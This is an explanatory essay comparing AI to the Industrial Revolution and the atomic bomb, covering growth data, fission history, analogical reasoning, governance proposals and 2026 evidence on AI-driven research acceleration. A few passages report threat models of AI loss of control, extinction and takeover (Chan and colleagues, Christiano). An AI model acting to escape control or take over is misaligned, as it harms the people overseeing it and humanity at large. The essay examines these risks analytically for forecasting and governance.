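# The Atomic Bomb, the Industrial Revolution and AI: A Historical Comparison

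## What is being compared, and how to judge a historical analogy

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with two historical events to judge how much it will matter. One is the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machine production and fossil energy that began in Britain around 1760 and was followed by sustained growth in income per person. The other is the building of the first atomic bombs by the Manhattan Project, a United States programme that ran from 1942 to 1946. The industrial comparison is usually about the size of the change AI may bring, and the nuclear one about its danger. Researchers use the term "transformative AI" to mean AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

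### The Industrial Revolution

Before the Industrial Revolution, incomes hardly grew despite new inventions. In Britain and Sweden, income per person rose and fell between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries with almost no overall growth, although the printing press and Newton's laws of motion both date from that period. Over the past 200 years, growth in the two countries has averaged around 1.5 per cent a year, according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper on that year's economics prize. At that rate, income doubles about every 47 years and grows almost twentyfold in two centuries.

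Joel Mokyr, the economic historian who won half of that prize, attributes the change to a new connection between two kinds of knowledge. Craftsmen had long known that certain methods worked, but not why, while scholars studied nature with little thought for practical uses. Once the two groups began to learn from each other, improvements led to further improvements. For example, new insights into atmospheric pressure and vacuums helped engineers make better steam engines.

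Tony Wrigley, another economic historian, emphasizes energy. Every earlier economy got its heat from wood and its motion from human and animal muscle, so the fixed supply of land limited growth. Coal removed that limit once the steam engine could turn heat into motion. Steam power so became a general-purpose technology, which is one that people use across most of the economy and improve for decades. But Wrigley also thinks the period opened a "Pandora's Box" of hazards. In the University of Cambridge's account of his work, he warns that dependence on fossil fuels may be pushing the world towards a tipping point, and that the dangers may prove as great as the gains.

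Such hazards are by-products, meaning harmful results of technical or industrial expansion that were not its purpose. Harms from production, such as smoke and radioactive waste, come from making something. Harms from use, such as lead poisoning from leaded petrol, come from using a product as intended. Expansion can also make possible an enabled weapon, which is a new weapon that relies on knowledge or factories people developed for other purposes.

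### Fission and the bomb

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. All uranium nuclei have 92 protons, but the number of neutrons varies. Uranium-238, which makes up over 99 per cent of natural uranium, has 146, and the rare uranium-235 has 143. Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project* that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford called hopes of harnessing the atom "moonshine". Five years later, just before Christmas 1938, the radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when bombarded with neutrons. The products weighed less than the original nucleus. By Einstein's formula E = mc², which equates mass and energy, the missing mass had become energy. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out how much, and Frisch named the process fission.

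Fission also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission causes two more, there are about a thousand fissions after ten steps and about 10²⁴ after eighty, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium-235. A reactor holds the number steady and produces heat for power, while a bomb lets it grow. Nuclear technology is therefore dual use, meaning it has both peaceful and destructive applications.

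A bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Uranium-235 and plutonium are fissile, while uranium-238 is not, though reactors can make plutonium from it. Obtaining enough fissile material was the great practical difficulty, because the two kinds of uranium behave identically in chemical reactions and have almost the same mass, which makes them hard to separate.

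The atomic bomb went from laboratory to battlefield in less than seven years. In August 1939 Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable, and Roosevelt approved a little money for research. The full programme began only in 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and employed 130,000 people at its peak. Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, date the first self-sustaining chain reaction to 2 December 1942, in Chicago. On 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test, the project's scientists exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert with a force of about 21 kilotons. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

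Nobody knows how many people the two bombs killed. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, finds that published figures cluster around two totals. The low one, about 110,000, comes from American government and military work in the 1940s. The high one, about 210,000, comes from a re-estimate by Japanese and international scientists in the 1970s, which included Korean forced labourers, commuters and others whom the earlier counts had missed. Much of the gap comes from different estimates of how many people were in the cities at the time. Wellerstein sees no defensible reason to average the totals, and advises anyone who quotes one to say who produced it.

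### Frontier models and compute

A present-day AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model on examples, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights to improve the output. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. This definition leaves open whether the model is dangerous, but policy writers sometimes include danger in theirs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, defines frontier AI as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety.

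Compute is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run these models. Because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, several of the proposals Hatz reviews would govern them somewhat as states govern fissile material. Such restrictions on the materials, machines or chips needed to build a technology are called input controls. The alternative is an end-use rule, a law that forbids a particular harmful use but leaves the underlying technology unrestricted.

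### How an analogy supports a conclusion

An argument from analogy uses known similarities between a familiar case and a less familiar one to infer that the less familiar case also has some further feature of the familiar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from pharmacology. In 1934, Schaumann was testing compounds with a chemical structure like morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests on animals and people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

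Counting similarities is not enough to judge an analogy. If swan A is the same colour as swan B, and B is the same colour as C, then A is the same colour as C. The same logic applies to line segments of the same length. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but we can't conclude that lines of the same length do too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required that, in the familiar case, the features shared with the new case be causally linked to the feature being inferred. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same link could hold in the new case.

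Hesse's condition may be too strict for science. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, based only on a list of twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. But he could test his prediction, and he added, "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can rerun 1945 or 1760, so a historical analogy has to rely much more on its causes.

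Each inference from a historical analogy therefore also needs its own shared cause. If Mokyr is right that growth took off because theory and practice began to improve each other, AI that speeds up research would share that cause, and the Nobel Prize paper suggests that AI could strengthen this feedback. If growth took off because coal lifted a limit on energy, as Wrigley argues, a forecast that AI will speed up growth needs another argument, since AI consumes energy and does not supply it. Neither explanation shows whether governments could restrict AI as they restrict plutonium, which depends on whether AI has an input that is as scarce and as hard to make.

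A comparison can also get the history wrong. Many works in Hatz's review contrast today's disagreement about AI risk with a united response to Hiroshima. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, considers it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age doubted that anyone could stop it, and the first international nuclear authority took over a decade to build. States also had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, since the technology itself didn't define one, and most later crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay.

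### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers compare AI to the atomic bomb and the Industrial Revolution to support three claims, and often move from one claim to another without saying so. The first is that AI will be as large an event as the bomb or the Industrial Revolution, in its benefits, its harms or both. The second is that AI is the same kind of thing, either a weapon like the bomb or a general-purpose technology like those of the Industrial Revolution. The third is that governments should handle AI as they handled the earlier technology.

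The Statement on AI Risk, signed by hundreds of AI and policy experts, put controlling AI on a level with preventing nuclear war. That is a claim about the size of the danger, and someone can sign it without thinking that AI is a weapon. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the third claim when he told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate founded in 1957, was a precedent for regulating technology. That claim has the most immediate consequences, because private companies lead AI development and their control of it is in dispute in 2026.

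In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI's risks to those of nuclear technology, calling them irreversible and potentially catastrophic. He specifies that this comparison is about consequences, not physics. He compares AI's economic effects to those of the Industrial Revolution. He departs from the nuclear model on control, arguing that AI spreads much faster than fission technology did and that treaties may be too slow.

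The Industrial Revolution shows how the first claim can be true and the third false. Few would call it a smaller event than the bomb, yet no government could have controlled it as governments later controlled nuclear weapons. It had no single rare ingredient for inspectors to count, and no event like the Trinity test marked its start. Wrigley says the ordinary Englishman of the 1790s knew there was a revolution in France but "would have been astonished" to hear of one at home. A parliament could pass an end-use rule against a particular harm from an engine or a mill, but it could not have controlled industrialisation as a whole, however large the coming changes were.

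### What researchers have used nuclear history for

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has made the fullest survey of how scholars draw on nuclear history for AI. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She defined that domain broadly, including Cold War arms races and deterrence theory as well as reactors and treaties. She found more works through reference lists, for a total of 43. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation, or argued for simply extending existing law to particular AI applications.

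Hatz's criteria favour writers who had already found a use for the analogy, because someone who thinks the comparison worthless has little reason to study a nuclear case closely and then draw recommendations from it. She cites the critics and lists their objections, but her sample of 43 works can't show how widely researchers accept the analogy.

She sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, before and just after anyone knows how to control it. Toby Ord infers from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that developers should not put off AI safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time later. The second is international security and strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states refrain from seeking dominance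 through superhuman AI because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. The third is international institutions and agreements, for which the IAEA is both the favourite model and the most criticised. The last is domestic safety regulation. Researchers in this area borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations, such as the principle that an operator must show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold.

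Hatz's central finding is that much of this work does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. Nuclear strategy provides a vocabulary for describing rivalry, including rivalry under different conditions. Nuclear history provides warnings about what fails. It also widens the range of options people are willing to discuss, because serious statesmen once considered handing atomic energy to an international body. She argues that, for warnings, the differences between the two technologies can themselves be the source of insight, since it is informative to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

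An analogy that serves all these purposes is hard to refute. If a nuclear policy that suits AI counts in the analogy's favour, and one that does not is treated as a useful lesson, no discovery about AI could count against the analogy. Hatz could reasonably answer that she is defending a practice rather than a theory, and that a vocabulary cannot be refuted. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* likewise separates conceptual from predictive reasoning by analogy. But a vocabulary that makes no predictions cannot support a forecast or a policy, and it can still influence what people look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy may become entrenched as researchers construct data to fit it.

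People keep using an analogy partly because it is convenient. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for relying on nuclear precedents. Two of them, the scale of the risk and the long record of rival powers building verifiable agreements, are substantive. The other is that nuclear deterrence offers "shared intuitions within the AI community". Those intuitions are a good reason to choose the example, since readers will follow it, but they are not evidence that AI behaves the same way.

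Using nuclear history to widen options has a similar limit. The history shows that people once took an idea seriously, which partly answers anyone who calls it unthinkable, but it does not show that the idea would work.

A warning, by contrast, is a prediction, so it holds only if the same cause is at work in both cases. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and they warn against AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. Fehner and Gosling emphasize instead that the Soviet Union wanted its own nuclear weapons and would not give up its veto over the authority's activities. Fairer terms might win over a rival in AI if the first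 explanation is the main one, but they might not if the second is, since a state determined to have the technology would refuse even a fair offer.

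## Could AI match or exceed the Industrial Revolution and the bomb?

The claim that AI could rival the Industrial Revolution owes its usual wording to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 was helping the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy choose its priorities. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought that defining transformative AI only by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions left a lot to personal judgement, so he added a more detailed version. On that version, AI counts as transformative if it meets any of these descriptions:

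- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of its wages, for about what human workers cost.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

The short definition is about effects and the detailed one is mostly about abilities, and Karnofsky says neither strictly implies the other. A system that could do half the world's paid work would meet the detailed definition even if no employer had started using it. Much of the current argument over AI's speed is about how long its effects will lag behind its abilities.

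In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at at least 10 per cent. He gave little weight to surveys of experts because he thought most respondents answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with a few junior researchers who were also his friends, including Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky conceded that undocumented conversations would not convince many people.

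Readers tended to take the definition of transformative AI to mean something smaller than intended. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) partly blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. Muehlhauser also explained in a footnote that the effects need not arrive by the forecast date. Developments in AI by then might only make them inevitable, just as the outcome of the Industrial Revolution may have been settled by 1810, before it had changed most people's lives. Ordinary growth figures in 2036 would therefore not prove the forecast wrong, which makes it hard to check.

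The full argument has several premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others. The first is that the Industrial Revolution changed human life more than anything else on record. The second is that AI could do enough of the world's work, especially its research, to cause a change at least as large. The third is that this change would spread through the whole economy. Some people add a fourth, that all this would take about a decade. The comparison with the bomb needs a separate premise about how bad the worst outcome could be.

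### How large the Industrial Revolution was

Two years earlier, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser had tried to measure the historical premise. He chose six measures of human well-being with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, the share of people living in a democracy, and a score for war-making capacity, which he used as a stand-in for technological power in general. All six changed little for nearly three thousand years and then changed dramatically shortly after 1800. Average life expectancy had moved by perhaps five years before industrialisation, but by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak.

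Wars and plagues had little effect by comparison. By Muehlhauser's estimates, the First World War killed about 0.8 per cent of the world's people and the Second about 2.9 per cent. On a graph of world population, the Second World War is a small kink, after which the earlier trend resumes. The Black Death killed nearly 10 per cent, but he found no lasting effect on any of the six measures.

Some of the early flatness comes from how he drew the graphs. For life expectancy and poverty, he used smooth lines where no yearly data exist. His data on democracy begin in 1800, so he set earlier years to zero. The figures for energy and war-making cover only the most advanced regions of East and West, and he found no long-run data on happiness or social ties. He also assumed that the Industrial Revolution caused the later changes, an assumption he called "quite plausibly wrong". Still, the rise after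 1800 is so large that better early data would be unlikely to change the main result.

Income is the most useful measure for judging claims about AI, because people can state those claims as growth rates. Muehlhauser used the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world income per person, in 1990 dollars. The estimates stay between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then reach $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Growth was close to zero before 1800. It averaged roughly 0.8 per cent a year from 1800 to 1850, assuming income in 1800 was near $200. It then averaged 1.6 per cent until 1900 and 2.3 per cent in the twentieth century.

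Other historians give lower totals. Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* puts the richest modern economies at ten to twenty times the average wealth of 1800. That is growth of 1.2 to 1.5 per cent a year over two centuries, close to the 1.5 per cent that the Nobel Prize paper gives for Britain and Sweden. DeLong's series implies that the average for the whole world rose more than thirtyfold. The estimates therefore differ by a factor of two or more, but all show a large increase.

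The Industrial Revolution may also have been less of a break than Muehlhauser's graphs suggest. As the world economy grew over the millennia, it took less time to double. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* mentions a plot of the economy's size against its doubling time, in which the Industrial Revolution fell almost exactly on the trend. The researchers call this analysis very crude and say they have not properly investigated the question. If they are right, the revolution was part of a much longer acceleration, and a further acceleration would be less surprising than it seems to people who regard the revolution as a unique event.

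### Ten times the impact, ten times faster

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes a much stronger claim than Karnofsky's. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he estimated that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and happen ten times faster, over "a decade instead of a century". He multiplied these to get "a hundred X" and added that this was probably an underestimate. He was speaking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, not today's models. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him using the same formula on a podcast, where he also called AI "a bit overhyped" in the short run.

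Hassabis did not say what he meant by impact. If he meant the factor *M* by which income per person rises over *n* years, the yearly growth rate is *M*^(1/*n*) − 1. The table compares three possible readings with the growth rates from DeLong's figures.

| Period or reading | Rise in income per person | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1800–1850 | about 1.5 times | 0.8% | 85 years |
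| World, 1850–1900 | 2.3 times | 1.6% | 42 years |
| World, 1900–2000 | 9.6 times | 2.3% | 31 years |
| Tenfold in a century | 10 times | 2.3% | 30 years |
| Tenfold in a decade | 10 times | 26% | 3 years |
| Hundredfold in a decade | 100 times | 58% | 18 months |

Taken literally, Hassabis's words fit the hundredfold rise. If a century of industrial growth multiplied income by ten, then ten times that impact is a factor of a hundred, and he allows a decade for it. A tenfold rise in a decade would account for "ten times faster" but not for "ten times the impact". He can't mean a tenfold rise in a century, because that would only repeat the twentieth century. His own "hundred X" is the same number, but he got it by multiplying the size of the change by its speed, which gives the amount of change per year and not the total.

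The answer also depends on which century counts as the Industrial Revolution. World income grew by a factor of about 3.4 between 1800 and 1900. Multiplying income by ten times that factor, or 34, in a decade would require growth of 42 per cent a year.

Hassabis introduced the formula with "I sometimes describe it" and offered no calculation, so it would be unfair to hold him to any of these numbers. But he does apply it to economics, complaining at Stanford that economists ask where AI is appearing in GDP when they should be planning for ten times the Industrial Revolution. Even under the gentler of the two decade-long readings, average income would double every three years, growing about eleven times as fast as it did in the twentieth century.

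Karnofsky's definition requires far less. It doesn't specify a speed, so a change as large as industrialisation would satisfy it even if it took a century. But it does require a transition. AI that merely kept growth at 2.3 per cent would help to produce another tenfold rise in a hundred years, yet few people would call that a second Industrial Revolution. The first one stood out because growth went from almost nothing to a steady rate.

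### Why the bomb needs a different scale

The atomic bomb had almost no visible effect on most of Muehlhauser's measures. It did not noticeably change income growth or life expectancy. Even the higher estimate of deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 210,000, is less than half a per cent of the roughly 50 million deaths in the Second World War. The bomb's effect appears only in the score for war-making capacity, which Muehlhauser took from the historian Ian Morris.

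Morris compares nuclear and conventional weapons by their explosive force. The United States Eighth Air Force dropped 700,000 tons of explosive on Germany in three years. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single bomb with the force of 50 to 57 million tons of TNT, at least seventy times as much. That was more than two thousand times the force of the Trinity test sixteen years earlier. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had deployed 255 missiles of a type that could carry a warhead with the force of 25 million tons.

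The bomb increased the amount of destruction that one decision could cause. That change doesn't show up in averages unless somebody uses the weapons on a large scale. Muehlhauser tried to estimate how many deaths it would take to undo the gains since 1800. No event in recorded history has quickly killed more than about a tenth of humanity, so he had no direct precedent. He took the worst disaster of the industrial era, the First World War and the 1918 influenza together, which killed about 4.1 per cent of humanity. He multiplied that by four and rounded to 15 per cent, or about 1.1 billion people when he wrote in 2017. He called the choice somewhat arbitrary. In a shorter companion piece, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, he suggested that improving human life once depended on productivity and political freedom, but that since the invention of nuclear weapons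 people have also had to worry about survival.

The claim that AI could exceed both the Industrial Revolution and the bomb is therefore two claims, one about how much AI could transform ordinary life and one about the worst harm it could do. Either could be true without the other. AI could double the economic growth rate without ever causing a catastrophe, or it could cause a catastrophe before making anyone much richer.

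The evidence differs too. Nobody has observed a full nuclear war, but estimates of the damage can start from measured explosions and known numbers of warheads. The case that AI could do worse rests instead on reasoning about what very capable systems might do, along with some early incidents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers a loss of control over AI systems that could, at the extreme, end in human extinction. No war can do more than that, so if the scenario is possible at all, AI's worst case is at least as bad as the bomb's. The scenario's likelihood is much harder to estimate. Unlike a nuclear attack, it could happen without anyone ordering it.

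### How AI could speed up growth

The main argument for very fast growth is that AI could do research, including research on AI. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a loop in which better AI systems add to the research workforce, because companies can run many copies of them, and the larger workforce then produces still better systems. They concentrate on software because it can be put to use almost immediately, while new chips take years to design and manufacture. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

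Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, which works against the loop. Economists compare these two forces using the returns to research effort, *r*. After full automation, progress fades if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

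A software explosion could face several obstacles. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if those tests must grow in proportion to the largest models. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the tests must grow this way. Training a large model can take three months or more, however capable its designers are. Useful data may run short, and some research tasks may be hard to automate.

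Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop already sustains itself while AI automates only part of the work. Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 per cent change in another. Let *s* be the effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which researchers find new improvements, *a* the effect of AI's abilities on that rate, and *b* the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities. Progress keeps accelerating, with no extra people or compute, when

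*s* + *a* × *b* > 1.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more researchers. AI adds the second term. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the condition holds if each one-point rise on a standard index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. By this estimate, AI was helping to improve itself in September 2026, but not enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

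Crossing that threshold would speed up AI research, but it might not speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The loop can run even if only the narrow ones improve. AI might improve quickly at coding and much of mathematics, where answers are comparatively easy to check, and slowly at work where success is harder to verify.

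Economists also disagree about how much a few slow steps would hold back everything else. If AI made nine tenths of a research project instantaneous but left the last tenth as slow as before, the whole project would go only ten times faster. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models, by Philippe Aghion, Charles Jones and others, in which the tasks that are hardest to improve limit growth. It contrasts them with a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can still explode if automation reaches new tasks quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast automation can remove the remaining bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues themselves acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

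### Why adoption may take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for slower change, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI could be transformative, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They argue that invention, product development and adoption happen at different speeds, and that adoption is slow. A company can install new software in a day, but may need years to retrain its staff, reorganise their work and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

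Their precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings and ways of working around electric power, which took decades. Narayanan predicts in his slides on the essay that AI's transformative effects will also unfold "over decades". He cites early figures showing that 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

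In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon outperform them. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic in the United States has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did then. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. A clinic may hire more specialists because each of them can now do more. One hospital can't represent a whole economy, but the case shows that a forecast about jobs can go badly wrong when it considers only what the technology can do.

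The Industrial Revolution was also slow. It began around 1760, but Muehlhauser dates the turn in most of his measures to between 1800 and 1880, and the fastest growth came later. Slow adoption is therefore no reason to think AI's eventual effects will be smaller. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Hassabis's timeline of a decade is wrong, but AI could still meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

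They have also clarified what would change their minds. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says their framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives AI that improves itself as an example. He still doubts that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities do. Both sides now take self-improving AI seriously, and they differ mainly over how quickly its effects would spread beyond the laboratory.

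### The evidence in late 2026

Automation has moved quickly inside the AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. These are the company's own figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could finish in hours or days.

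METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for an effect on the pace of progress by examining Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the main figures. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed, but stressed how uncertain that guess was. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence for that conclusion.

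The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, attributed four fifths of the estimate's extra 0.9 to AI, which implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. In its most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecast dates earlier. Barring a deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

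Others moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also cites many sceptics.

METR's result supports the first half of the argument for explosive growth much better than the second. Most of the tests behind the score have clear goals and checkable answers, so they measure the kind of narrow ability that Cunningham and colleagues say could accelerate by itself. The near doubling of the pace on these tests is strong evidence that AI research has sped up at one leading company, but it is little guide to how soon hospitals, builders or governments will work differently. Slow adoption in fields like radiology, in turn, does not show that the loop inside AI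 companies is weak, because that loop can continue even if hospitals don't change. To tell whether AI is on course for the growth Hassabis describes, economists would have to see the acceleration reach work whose results are hard to check, and then output across the economy.

Past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust new ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. Most other people underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were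 still too cautious. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

Given that record, it is reasonable to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or a year or two later, and to give generalists' slower forecasts less weight than their reputation might suggest. But these scores are for predictions about what AI can do. They are much less useful for judging a prediction that average income will double every three years, because that depends on how fast everyone else can put AI to use.

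## The Manhattan Project and the AI build-out as industrial undertakings

AI companies have not yet transformed the wider economy, but their building programs are already large enough to compare with the Manhattan Project. In both cases, a discovery by a few people in laboratories was of little use without enormous industrial facilities. The two undertakings differ in size, but even more in who pays, what the money is for and how much outsiders know about it.

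### Why a physics discovery needed factories

By March 1940, physicists at Columbia University and the University of Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235 and not the far more common uranium-238. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and a bomb needs it in concentrated form, but at first nobody knew how much. As Gosling recounts, a British committee estimated in 1941 that 10 kilograms would be enough. Later that year an American committee gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms.

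Producing 10 kilograms of uranium-235 requires at least 1.4 tonnes of natural uranium, and producing 100 kilograms requires at least 14 tonnes. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, roughly four fifths of it uranium-235. About 7 tonnes of natural uranium contain that much uranium-235, but the bomb required much more because no separation process recovers all the uranium-235 that goes through it.

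The obstacle was separating the two kinds of uranium atom, not the weight of metal, since seven tonnes of uranium would fit on one lorry. The atoms differ in mass by only about 1 per cent, and every method of sorting them had to exploit that difference. One method was to send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones slightly more, and collect the two streams separately. With the laboratory instrument of 1940, separating one gram would have taken 27,000 years, and separating fifty kilograms would have taken 1.35 billion years. Ernest Lawrence, at the University of California, rebuilt one of his particle accelerators as a much larger separator called a calutron, and the project eventually installed more than a thousand of them.

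Another method, gaseous diffusion, used a porous barrier that lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily than heavier ones. Each pass enriches the gas only a little, so engineers had to send it through a long chain of stages. The barrier had to resist corrosion and contain millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch. In late 1942 nobody was sure that industry could make enough of it before the war ended. Physicists also tried centrifuges, which work on the same principle as a cream separator. A useful output would have required tens of thousands of them, and vibration kept breaking parts of the test machines. The project dropped the idea in November 1942.

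Plutonium, which reactors make from uranium-238, offered a way to avoid separating isotopes, the different kinds of atom of one element. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them chemically, which in 1941 was expected to be cheaper and simpler.

The Manhattan Project also needed scale. The first reactor, in Chicago, contained 400 tons of graphite and 56 tons of uranium metal and oxide. It first ran at half a watt, and ten days later at 200 watts. A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium per day for every megawatt of heat it produces. President Truman put the amount of plutonium in the Trinity device at thirteen pounds, or about six kilograms, in a diary entry included in physicist Cameron Reed's collection of quotations about the project. At 200 watts, the Chicago reactor would have needed about 80,000 years to make that much. The first production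 reactor at Hanford, with a planned output of 250 megawatts, could make it in under a month.

### The three sites and the companies behind them

The Army began looking for a site in the early summer of 1942, before anyone knew how the plants would separate the uranium or how big the reactors would be, Oak Ridge chemist Bill Wilcox told Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history archive. The Army soon chose a valley in Tennessee for the separation plants. Theodore Rockwell, an engineer, told the same archive that the Army had to build a whole city from nothing, with churches, bowling alleys and one of the largest bus systems in the country.

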